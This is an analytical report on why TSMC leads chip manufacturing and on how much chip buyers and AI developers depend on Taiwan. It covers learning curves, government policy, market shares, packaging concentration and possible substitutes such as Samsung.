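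In Goldberg and colleagues' preferred estimate, a foundry learns 18 percent as much from making a wafer on another technology as from making one on the same technology, and 14 percent as much from a wafer made abroad on the same technology. Suppose a leader has made 8 million wafers on a technology and a foreign follower has made 1 million. With Goldberg and colleagues' learning exponent, b, of 0.36, the follower's costs would be about 2.1 times the leader's if each learned only from its own output. If each also learned from the other, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, which would still leave the follower with much higher costs.

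Customers and equipment makers may carry chipmaking knowledge across borders. For example, when TSMC develops an improvement with the equipment maker ASML, other foundries may get it through ASML. But companies can also keep their technology to themselves, so foundries trying to catch up cannot count on this help.

The estimate of foreign learning relies on evidence that later entrants, such as China at 90 nanometres, started at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had. Subsidies for the first years of production could also have lowered those prices. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, although they found the pattern in every follower country. Their data end before N5 and N3 went into production.

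More recent news from TSMC suggests that learning does pass from one node to the next. N2's yield on a test memory chip rose from just over 50 percent in April 2023 to more than 80 percent in April 2024. A14 builds on the type of transistor TSMC introduced with N2, and its yield was already close to 90 percent in July 2026, roughly two years before its planned volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*.

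A foundry that expects its costs to fall as it gains experience has a reason to keep its early prices low. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that wafers from Taiwan would typically have cost 9 percent more if foundries there had ignored the future value of experience. The effect was larger than in any other country they studied. A new competitor therefore faces a leader that has lower costs and is willing to give up some profit to win the first orders.

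### Suppliers and engineers

TSMC's main sites in Taiwan lie along one high-speed railway, and the journey from Hsinchu to Kaohsiung takes about an hour and a half, so engineers can help at another site without moving house. One broken machine can hold up a whole production line, so it helps to have repair staff and spare parts nearby. UMC, Micron and the packaging companies use many of the same suppliers as TSMC, which gives those suppliers enough business to keep both on the island.

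Taiwan also trains many engineers for its size. Chiang reports that more than 40 percent of its university students studied engineering-related subjects in 2018, and says that good engineers at affordable wages helped TSMC become strong in manufacturing. Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive, studied at a university in Hsinchu and earned a doctorate in the United States. He then worked at a government research institute and taught at a Taiwanese university before joining TSMC in 1997.

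These advantages are hard to quantify. Irwin and Klenow found that companies learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, which suggests that, at least for memory chips, manufacturing knowledge does not spread mainly through local contacts. Nenni reports that TSMC's plants abroad have matched its Taiwanese yields. The local network probably matters more for the speed and cost of building and running plants than for producing working chips. If so, a plant abroad can succeed technically and still cost more.

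### Customers' trust

A chip designer has to show its foundry a product long before it goes on sale, and depends on the foundry for capacity when fabs are full. A foundry that sells its own chips has a reason to serve itself first. After GlobalFoundries, the American foundry that took over AMD's fabs, gave up the leading edge in 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC remained. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* pointed out that TSMC was the only one of the three that did not compete with any potential customers.

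A foundry that makes chips only for others, and so doesn't compete with its customers, can still fall behind, as GlobalFoundries and UMC did. Some customers will even buy from a competitor. Apple bought the processors for its early iPhones from Samsung, its main rival in phones. Customers' trust seems to help a foundry most when its technology is already as good as its competitors'.

Customers also want to know that a foundry will still be at the leading edge in five years. Shilov and Cutress point out that a company designing a chip for a 7-nanometre process will soon ask about 5 and 3 nanometres, and may not use the foundry at all if it doesn't plan to offer them. A customer that picks the wrong foundry has to redo much of its design to switch to another. A new foundry lacks TSMC's long record of delivering successive nodes.

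### What Taiwan's government did

In the early 1970s, companies in Taiwan assembled chips but did not make them. The government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973, and ITRI licensed chipmaking technology from the American electronics company RCA in 1976. The institute built a pilot plant and gradually moved on to mask making, design software and more complex chips. Taiwan had mostly small and medium-sized companies, none of which could have afforded this, so the state took on all the risk of the early research.

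ITRI then passed the technology to private industry through licences and new companies, including UMC in 1980 and later TSMC. The government put up almost half of TSMC's opening capital. It also built a science park in Hsinchu and offered companies cheap land and loans, tax breaks, and faster depreciation of research equipment. Since 2023 it has given large chip companies tax credits worth 25 percent of their spending on qualifying research and 5 percent of their spending on equipment for advanced processes.

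Other governments did similar things. In Japan, the trade ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology, and forced changes to the terms in 40 percent of cases. South Korea set up a public research institute that worked with its large conglomerates, which made 22 technology agreements with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985. In the United States, the armed forces bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits produced in 1965, which gave manufacturers a market while they were still learning.

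China has supported chipmaking for decades with many of the same policies, but it has not reached the leading edge. Goldberg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to access to foreign technology. American companies were willing to share technology with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which were American allies. China had less to offer foreign companies until its own market grew, and it now faces export controls. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. In a commentary on the research, Goldberg (2024) concludes that government support alone cannot guarantee success.

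Taiwan's policies explain its entry into the industry better than its present lead. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that from 2004 to 2019, after adjusting for wages, technology and quality, wafers cost 4 to 7 percent less to produce in six other places than in Taiwan. They interpret the difference as production subsidies, which would mean that Taiwan's foundries received the least. The exact figures are doubtful because the method attributes every unexplained cost difference to subsidies, and the estimates exclude support for research. But they give no sign that Taiwan gained its lead through unusually large production subsidies.

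### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Intel fell behind TSMC despite its size and experience, which suggests that these alone are not enough. Intel had led the industry for decades, and its capital expenditure in 2018 was about $15 billion, compared with about $10 billion at TSMC. In 2013 Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2016, but the process did not reach volume production until 2019. Other companies called a roughly equivalent process 7 nanometres, and TSMC began offering its version in 2018.

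Intel wanted its 10 nm node to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as its previous node, when the usual goal was about twice as many. It tried to do this without EUV machines, so it had to expose the wafer several times, in some cases up to six, to print a single fine feature, according to AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*. Electronic Design explained that the added steps raise the risk of defects. If a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure succeeds on 99 percent of chips, about 90 percent of the chips survive with one exposure per layer and about 55 percent survive with six.

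In April 2018 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told analysts that yields were improving more slowly than the company had expected. Murthy Renduchintala, who ran Intel's engineering, later said the team "took on way too much risk in one step", according to The Next Platform. TechPowerUp's *Intel's CEO Blames 10 nm Delay on being "Too Aggressive"* (2019) reports that Krzanich's successor, Bob Swan, also blamed the company's ambition.

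Intel's delay shows that a leader can lose its position within a single node, and TSMC could make a similar mistake. It also shows that a company can learn from volume only once its process works well enough to run in volume. Intel was stuck with small quantities for years, while TSMC's phone customers were ordering large numbers of small chips, which are easier to make on a new process. AMD moved its new processors to TSMC and was about to have a more advanced process than Intel for the first time this century, according to IEEE Spectrum.

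### GlobalFoundries' withdrawal

In August 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometre programme on hold indefinitely, although it had already installed at least one EUV machine (GlobalFoundries 2018). Gary Patton, its chief technology officer, told Shilov and Cutress that the decision was not due to technical problems. They noted that the schedule had already slipped, so Patton may have made the programme sound healthier than it was, but the financial reasons were strong enough on their own to explain the decision.

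GlobalFoundries' owner, the Abu Dhabi government investment fund Mubadala, had spent well over $20 billion on the company in ten years. The company's operating loss in 2017 was 27 percent of revenue. Continuing for another node or two would have cost a further $10 billion to $15 billion, including the larger fab required. According to Jones, even reaching 12,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres required $3 billion more, half of which the company would have had to borrow. The average foundry fab for 300-millimetre wafers could already process about 34,000 a month.

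Tom Caulfield, GlobalFoundries' new chief executive, visited customers and found little commitment to its 7-nanometre process. Many had no plans to use it, and those that did wanted more wafers than GlobalFoundries could make. AMD, the company's largest customer, had designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC. GlobalFoundries was too small to win the large customers, and it could not justify a larger fab without them.

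### Could enough money rebuild the industry anywhere?

Governments that subsidise fabs sometimes talk as if a large enough budget could reproduce Taiwan's industry. The argument needs four premises:

1. Money can buy the buildings and machines.
2. Money can buy the knowledge of how to use them.
3. A government can cover the losses until the new company catches up.
4. Customers will place orders once the fabs are ready.

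Most rich countries can buy the buildings and machines, but not quickly, because a newcomer would have to compete with TSMC, Samsung and Intel for the few dozen EUV machines that ASML delivers each year. China has the money, but export controls prevent it from buying them.

Knowledge is harder to buy, because a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from one made abroad. Licences can still help, as they did when GlobalFoundries abandoned its own 14-nanometre process, licensed Samsung's and got enough work from it to fill a fab. Japan's Rapidus is trying something similar with technology from IBM. But a company that licenses one node still has to develop or license the next, and the owner of the technology can refuse to license it.

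A backer could have to cover the losses for a very long time, because TSMC keeps moving to new nodes. Mubadala, one of the world's richest state funds, lost patience after ten years. A government worried about national security might be more patient, and the memory companies that Irwin and Klenow studied show that a new generation of technology can give newcomers an opening. But it would have to spend more than governments have offered so far. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for all companies combined, well below TSMC's capital expenditure budget for 2026 alone.

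Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives larger totals of more than $450 billion in private investment in the United States and more than $470 billion in South Korea. The Korean figure covers plans up to 2047, and much of the American figure is money that companies have promised but not yet spent.

Winning customers may be the hardest part. In the yield example, the rival would need a subsidy of about $16,000 on every $20,000 wafer to match the leader's cost per chip. For a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month, the subsidy would be about $1.9 billion a year, which a rich government could afford. But the fab would produce only about 700,000 good processors a year, while the leader would get nearly 3.5 million from the same number of wafers. Customers would also have to pay for a second design and risk a delay. The present shortage makes them more willing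 to accept this, because they may otherwise get no wafers.

A second leading-edge industry is still possible, but these objections suggest that it would take decades to build. Taiwan took 42 years to get from the RCA licence to passing Intel in 2018, and it had help from foreign companies that did not yet see it as a rival. A government that mainly wants leading-edge chips made on its own soil could get them sooner by paying TSMC to build there. This would make it less dependent on Taiwan, though still just as dependent on TSMC.

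## How far chip buyers and AI developers depend on Taiwan

Many published figures do not separate dependence on TSMC from dependence on Taiwan. TSMC's share of foundry revenue includes sales from its plants outside Taiwan. Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity includes every such factory on the island, whoever owns it. TSMC's share of AI accelerators covers only one type of chip. Dependence is the harm a buyer would suffer if a source failed, so it also varies with how long the source would take to replace.

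| Quantity | Newest figure or estimate |
|---|---|
| TSMC's share of foundry revenue | 75% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres | Roughly two-thirds (the familiar 92% describes 2019) |
| TSMC's share of AI accelerators | Nearly all outside China, and probably more than 90% worldwide |
| Time needed to replace TSMC | About two years for one chip design, if another foundry has room; three years or more for new capacity |

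Market researchers publish the revenue share every quarter. The other entries are estimates with wide margins of error.

### Foundry revenue

TSMC earned 75 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73 percent in the second, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung had 6.4 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, about 5 percent. Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026) cites an estimate of $62.3 billion for the whole market, which is consistent with TSMC's revenue of $46.7 billion. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives similar shares for the second quarter, with TSMC at 72.5 percent, Samsung at 5.9 percent and SMIC at 5.4 percent.

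TSMC had just over half of the foundry market five years ago. The first two rows below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* (2023), and the rest come from the firm's 2026 figures.

| Quarter | TSMC | Samsung | UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 53% | 16% | 7% |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 65% | 10% | 6% |
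| Third quarter of 2025 | 72% | 7% | 4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 75% | 6% | 4% |

The two sets of figures may define the market slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 22 points. TSMC also took $4.3 billion of the $5.5 billion in quarterly revenue that the ten largest foundries added between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to the company figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

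TSMC's share of revenue differs from its share of chips because it charges more for an advanced wafer than other foundries charge for older ones, and prices are rising. If TSMC earns $75 of every $100 in the market and raises its prices by 10 percent, while its rivals' prices and everyone's volumes stay the same, its share of revenue rises to almost 77 percent. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain saw the October earnings conference as an unusually open assertion of TSMC's bargaining power.

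The share also depends on which companies the researchers include. *TSMC's 35% Market Share Makes It World's Biggest Chipmaker* (Zafar) puts TSMC at only 35 percent, with Intel second. That figure covers a wider category, which Counterpoint Research (2026) calls Foundry 2.0. It also includes packaging and testing companies, mask makers, and companies that make their own non-memory chips. The 35 percent understates how much a company like Nvidia depends on TSMC, because Nvidia can't use a plant that another chipmaker fills with its own products. But the 75 percent overstates how much buyers of ordinary server processors depend on TSMC, because Intel makes those in its own fabs.

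Neither percentage is Taiwan's share, because TSMC's revenue includes sales from its plants in the United States, Japan and China, and three of its smaller competitors, UMC, Vanguard and Powerchip, are also Taiwanese. The four companies together had 78 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The island itself had somewhat less, since some of their plants are abroad.

### Where "92 percent of advanced chips" comes from

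The best-known figure about Taiwan's chips is that the island makes 92 percent of the most advanced ones. It comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, published with the consulting firm BCG in April 2021. The report put 92 percent of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* gives the same figures.

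People who repeat the number usually leave out the details. It described logic capacity in 2019, which is what fabs could have produced if they had run full, not their output or sales. It also relied on the names of nodes. A strict limit of "below 10" leaves out Intel's 10-nanometre process, which was roughly comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version "Intel 7". Sorting fabs by name would then have added a large amount of advanced capacity to the United States' total because of the new name alone.

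The 92 percent figure still appears in new research. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how few suppliers there are at each stage of the AI industry and puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 percent. Akimitsu cites work by Khan and colleagues from 2021 rather than the SIA report, but a note describes all the entries in the table as 2025 market figures, which a 2021 source cannot support.

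The next SIA and BCG study, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), put Taiwan at 69 percent of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022 and South Korea at 31 percent. Taiwan had lost no fabs since 2019, but Samsung had added capacity, and these shares also depend a good deal on which production lines the researchers treat as advanced. The study forecast that Taiwan's share would fall to 47 percent by 2032 and that the United States' share would rise from zero to 28 percent, assuming that companies finish the plants they have announced. A set of slides on the same study, BCG and SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), forecast $2.3 trillion of investment in fabs worldwide by 2032.

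Taiwan's share can look very different under a narrower definition. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had products from their 2-nanometre-class processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip was not due until the third. For a few months, then, no product on sale contained a chip of this newest class made in Taiwan. TSMC was already making such chips in volume, and they brought in their first revenue in the second quarter.

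Taiwan's share of chipmaking capacity below 10 nanometres is probably about two-thirds in 2026, give or take perhaps ten percentage points. Since 2022, Intel's new processes and TSMC's first Arizona fab have lowered the share, while TSMC's expansion in Taiwan has raised it.

Sales to outside customers give a higher number, because those customers mostly choose TSMC. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from nodes of 7 nanometres and below: 33 percent from 3 nanometres, 28 percent from 5, 10 percent from 7 and 8 percent from 2. If wafers made up a little under nine-tenths of the company's revenue, and packaging and other services the rest, TSMC sold about $32 billion of advanced wafers that quarter. Samsung's whole foundry business had sales of about $4 billion. Even if all of those sales had come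 from advanced nodes, TSMC would have had 89 percent of the two companies' total.

Some of TSMC's advanced wafers now come from Arizona, and SMIC sells some 7-nanometre chips, so Taiwan's share of the advanced wafers that foundries sell is probably between 80 and 90 percent. The old figure of 92 percent is still roughly right for a company that has no fab and needs to buy advanced wafers, but it is well above Taiwan's share of advanced production across all the world's factories.

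### Who makes AI accelerators

TSMC's share is even higher in AI accelerators. It makes the main processor chips for the accelerators designed by Nvidia, by Nvidia's main American rival and by the four largest cloud and social media companies.

| Designer | Accelerator | TSMC node |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell | N4, a refinement of N5 |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3 |
| AMD | MI350 series | N3 |
| Google | Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU | N3 |
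| Amazon | Trainium2 | N5 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | N3 |
| Meta | Second-generation MTIA | N5 |

Most of this information comes from the designers' announcements, and some details on Google's and Amazon's chips come from trade reports. Market research on TSMC fits the same pattern. TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives 4Q25 Global Top 10 Foundries Revenue Up 2.6% QoQ* (2026) attributes strong demand for advanced nodes in late 2025 to tight supplies of AI server GPUs and Google's TPUs. TrendForce also reports that orders for GPUs and custom accelerators had filled all of TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre capacity by the second quarter of 2026.

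Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. The firm is almost certainly Nvidia, so the figure measures a designer's share of the market rather than a manufacturer's. If Nvidia lost half its sales to Google and AMD, its share would fall to 43 percent, but TSMC's would hardly change because it makes chips for all three.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Google's and Amazon's much of the rest. TSMC makes the processors for all three. The largest exception is Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators now rely on SMIC. Samsung also makes AI chips for a few customers, including Tesla. These exceptions are small enough that TSMC's chips probably provide more than 90 percent of worldwide capacity, though nobody publishes an exact count.

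AI developers mostly rent their computing from cloud companies, so they are two or three contracts away from TSMC. Some have deliberately spread their purchases across several chip designers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI has signed agreements for hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras. This protects a developer if one designer raises its prices or has a faulty product, but it gives almost no protection against a failure at TSMC, which makes the processors for all of these designers.

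Competition between AI models doesn't reduce dependence on Taiwan either. Akimitsu finds that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the most popular provider had 19 percent of usage in July 2026. A customer who dislikes one model can switch to another within minutes, but the second model probably runs on chips from the same fabs.

Buyers of AI accelerators depend on TSMC much more than TSMC depends on accelerator sales. Accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's 2025 revenue, or about $22 billion. TSMC forecasts that this revenue will grow by an average of a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year to 2029. At that rate, it would reach about $34 billion in 2026, roughly a fifth of the company's revenue for the year. The true figure may be higher, because demand in 2026 beat TSMC's forecasts.

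Besides accelerators, AI servers need ordinary processors and network chips, which TSMC also makes. TrendForce found that the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, raised demand for server processors in early 2026. Server processors and network chips partly explain why TSMC earns far more from high-performance computing as a whole than from accelerators.

### Packaging and the Herfindahl index

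Concentration is even higher in packaging than in wafers. TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need, according to the 2025 TrendForce estimate that Akimitsu uses. To compare this with other markets, Akimitsu calculates the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

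where each s is one company's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Ten companies with 10 percent each score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, so TSMC's 90 percent of packaging contributes 8,100 on its own. If a single rival had the other 10 percent, it would add only 100. If ten rivals had 1 percent each, they would add 10 between them. The total is between 8,100 and 8,200 in either case.

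Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. For packaging, that number is about 1.2. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to five or six equal-sized companies.

| Market | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models (on OpenRouter) | 19% | About 1,150 |
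| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Foundry revenue | 72.5% | About 5,350 |
| Advanced packaging for AI | 90% | At least 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% | 10,000 |

All the rows come from Akimitsu except foundry revenue, which is calculated from the second-quarter shares in Evertiq. TSMC accounts for about 98 percent of that row's score. The same calculation with Counterpoint's shares gives a score of about 5,700 for the third quarter of 2026, compared with just over 3,100 at the end of 2021.

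The index measures concentration among companies but ignores where their plants are, a weakness that matters for Taiwan. Two packaging companies that split the market equally would score 5,000 whether their plants were on different continents or in the same city, but a single earthquake could stop both only if they were in the same city. ASE, the most important packaging company after TSMC, is also Taiwanese, so Taiwan's share of packaging may be higher than TSMC's.

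Counting by country instead of by developer can give a very different result. Akimitsu uses Epoch AI's records of which organisations release leading AI models to calculate an index of about 490 by developer in 2025. Grouping the same records by country raises the index above 5,000, because almost all the developers are American or Chinese.

The 90 percent figure also needs some care, because CoWoS is TSMC's name for its own method and a strict count would give TSMC nearly everything by definition. Intel and others sell packaging that does a similar job under different names, but an accelerator designed for CoWoS can't simply switch to another method, because the chip's layout and the position of the memory depend on the packaging. TSMC also hands some steps to outside companies, and SETN's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) reported in October that TSMC had found another.

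Packaging capacity is scarce, and large customers reserve it long in advance. In mid-2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take around 60 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026, Broadcom 15 percent and AMD 11 percent. It put the total at about a million wafers. Broadcom's share is largely for the accelerators it helps Google and other companies design. TSMC has expanded since that forecast, but a new chip designer with a good product can still be unable to sell many chips because larger customers have reserved so much of the capacity.

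Packaging also limits how much a fab outside Taiwan can reduce this dependence. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, in October 2025, its chips still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant near TSMC's Arizona site and planned to start production there in early 2028. TSMC also intends to package chips in Arizona.

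Until such plants open, the number of accelerators that can be finished without Taiwan depends on the scarcest stage:

finished accelerators = the smallest of (processors, sets of memory, packaging capacity)

Suppose that fabs outside Taiwan made 20 percent of the world's AI processors, but only 5 percent of suitable packaging capacity was outside Taiwan. Without Taiwan's supply, the world could finish only 5 percent of its usual number of accelerators, because the remaining processors could not be packaged. Making more wafers abroad would not raise output unless packaging capacity there also grew, and doubling that capacity would double output.

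### What TSMC needs from other companies

TSMC cannot make AI chips alone. It buys its machines and materials from a few foreign companies, and several of those supply markets are as concentrated as its own.

| What TSMC or its customers need | Main suppliers | When a loss of supply would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker | New capacity stops at once; existing machines run until they need parts |
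| Silicon wafers | Five companies with about 90% of the market, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan | When stocks run out |
| Light-sensitive coatings for EUV | Mostly Japanese companies | When stocks run out, and the coatings do not keep for long |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence of the United States, and Siemens of Germany | When customers design their next chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | As soon as packaging lines have used up their stock |

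ASML has the largest market share in this table, but TSMC could keep producing for some time without a new EUV machine, because its existing machines would keep working with spare parts and help from ASML's engineers. A missing chemical would stop production much sooner, so in the short run TSMC depends more on materials than on new machines, even though materials cost far less.

TSMC had a small disruption of this kind in early 2019, when a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, ruined a large number of wafers at one fab. TSMC said the accident would reduce its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. The company had other supplies of the coating, so it could make up for most of the loss in the following months.

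Design software has the lowest index among the stages of chipmaking that Akimitsu measures, at 2,030. Switching suppliers is harder than that number suggests, because a designer in the middle of a project has years of files and checks that work with one supplier's programs, and the foundry has to certify any replacement. But a chip already in production needs no further design work, so a fab could go on making existing products for months or years.

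The memory companies and TSMC depend on each other. Most of the accelerators on TSMC's packaging lines would be useless without HBM. SK Hynix buys the logic chip at the bottom of its newest type of memory stack, HBM4, from TSMC, so an interruption in Taiwan could also reduce the supply of Korean memory. Samsung makes its own version of that chip, and Counterpoint Research says demand for it is one reason Samsung's 4-nanometre process is busy.

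TSMC depends more on ASML than ASML does on TSMC. TSMC is ASML's largest customer for EUV machines, and ASML would lose a great deal of revenue without it, but ASML could survive for a while on orders from Samsung, Intel and the memory companies. TSMC has no other supplier of EUV machines. Similarly, if one AI chip designer left, TSMC could fill much of its capacity with other products, but the designer would have trouble finding another foundry.

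### Market share and the time it takes to replace a supplier

A supplier with 5 percent of a market can matter more than one with 70 percent. Imagine two parts that every AI server needs. One company makes 70 percent of the first part, but its competitors have idle factories and could replace its output in a month. Another company makes 5 percent of the second part. Its competitors are already working at full capacity, and new production takes two years. If nobody has any stock, a rough measure of the harm is

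output lost = share of supply lost × time needed to replace it

The industry loses 0.7 months of output (0.70 × 1) if the large supplier fails and 1.2 months (0.05 × 24) if the small one fails. The large supplier's failure does less damage even though its market share is 14 times as large.

The example is deliberately simplified. It leaves out that buyers usually have some stock and that scarce parts go first to whoever will pay the most. Some buyers would also lose more than others. A server maker that had designed its products around the small supplier's part would lose all of its output rather than 5 percent. Nvidia is in a similar position. TSMC has 75 percent of the foundry market, but it makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors.

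A part's price is an equally poor guide to how much buyers depend on it. Akimitsu points out that when the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a material makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of an accelerator and its price doubles, the accelerator costs 0.1 percent more to make, which buyers would barely notice. But if the material is unavailable, manufacturers can't make the accelerator at all.

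Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, which gives an index of 9,804, yet gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost. The small chips that let data-centre staff monitor and restart servers remotely are a similar case. The Taiwanese company Aspeed designs most of them, and TSMC makes them on old nodes. They cost very little compared with an Nvidia GPU, but a cloud company would not want to install thousands of servers without them.

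Buyers of mature chips and buyers of AI accelerators depend on Taiwan in different ways. Buyers of mature chips can turn to other foundries, although redesigning and testing a car part can still take a year or more. TSMC makes a very high share of AI accelerators and would take a long time to replace.

A cloud company can move some of its work from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs in weeks or months, mainly by changing software, but this helps only if the problem is with Nvidia rather than TSMC. A chip designer that wants to leave TSMC has to redo much of its design and then wait months for the first wafers. Customers normally allow two to three years for a new chip, so two years is a fair estimate for a designer in a hurry. The industry as a whole can replace TSMC only as fast as it can build new fabs and raise their yields.

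Unlike fuel or food, accelerators are not used up when AI developers run a model, so if TSMC stopped production tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would go on working and existing AI services could continue. But developers would lose the new chips they need to grow and to replace old ones. A company that planned to keep the same number of accelerators for the next two years would suffer little at first, but one that had promised its customers twice as much computing would be in trouble within months.

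Other foundries could not fill that gap quickly with their existing capacity. Samsung had 6.4 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter, compared with TSMC's 75 percent. If Samsung doubled its output and gave every additional wafer to TSMC's customers, it would replace less than 9 percent of TSMC's sales.

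## Other companies that could make advanced chips

Apart from TSMC, only Samsung and Intel have leading-edge chips on the market. Both have processes that could make AI accelerators, but few AI chip designers have ordered from them, and Intel can't make enough processors for its own customers. In China, SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei without EUV machines. Rapidus in Japan is a newcomer. If TSMC's AI output vanished, these companies could probably replace a few percent of it within a year and about a fifth within three.

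### What a substitute needs

A substitute for TSMC needs a process good enough for AI chips, though not necessarily the newest. It also has to get good yields on large chips in large volumes, and it needs its own advanced packaging or a partner with spare capacity. Chip designers need software and ready-made circuit blocks that work with its process. The foundry also needs fab capacity that isn't already taken up by other products.

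Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. In late 2026, for example, Intel had finished server wafers that it could not turn into processors because of a shortage of packaging materials, according to 华尔街见闻's *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (2026).

Many claims about new competitors concern plans. The table lists plans separately from production for the four projects that American chip designers could use.

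| Project | In production in late 2026 | Planned or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2-nanometre chips; logic chips for HBM; early production at Taylor, Texas | Large volumes of Tesla's AI5 chip; possible orders from Broadcom |
| Intel | 18A processors for its own products | 18A-P chips for outside customers; packaging for Microsoft; 14A chips in 2028 |
| Rapidus | Too little to rank among the ten largest foundries | Leading-edge chips based on IBM's technology |
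| Terafab | Nothing | A fab using Intel's 14A; a possible role for TSMC |

### Samsung

Samsung comes closest to meeting all the requirements. It has a 2-nanometre process and long experience making chips for other companies, and it produces both HBM and processors.

Even so, the shortage at TSMC has brought Samsung little new business. Samsung's foundry revenue was $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, only 1.8 percent more than in the first, according to Evertiq. The ten largest foundries together grew by 11.5 percent, and Samsung grew the least. If customers saw its process as nearly equal to TSMC's, its sales should have risen faster, unless its fabs were full.

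Tesla is Samsung's most important AI customer. It signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, according to *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026). The contract is worth more than a year of revenue for Samsung's foundry at its recent rate, and about a month of revenue for TSMC.

The first of these chips, AI5, is for self-driving systems. According to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026), Samsung finished its version of the design in July 2026 and planned to make the chip at Taylor on its latest 2-nanometre process. Some of the details came from a Samsung engineer's LinkedIn post, which he deleted after the press reported it.

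Tesla is also having AI5 made at TSMC. Shilov (2026) reports in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* that the TSMC version reached the same stage several months earlier. Tesla now has some protection if either foundry fails, but it had to pay for two versions of the design. Most AI chip designers have only a TSMC version and would have to start a second one after trouble began at TSMC.

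Samsung's Taylor fab began production in September, earlier than planned. Wafers take months to process, so it had probably delivered few finished chips by early December. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Tesla's delivery schedule and possible 2-nanometre orders from Broadcom depend on competitive yields and steady output at Taylor. Broadcom's orders would matter more for AI data centres than Tesla's, because Broadcom helps Google and other companies design their accelerators.

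Samsung has had yield problems before, and *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, from Tom's Hardware, connects them with the Tesla deal. A large customer with a long contract can help raise yields. The US government also awarded Samsung up to $4.7 billion for its Texas plants in December 2024.

### Intel's 18A process

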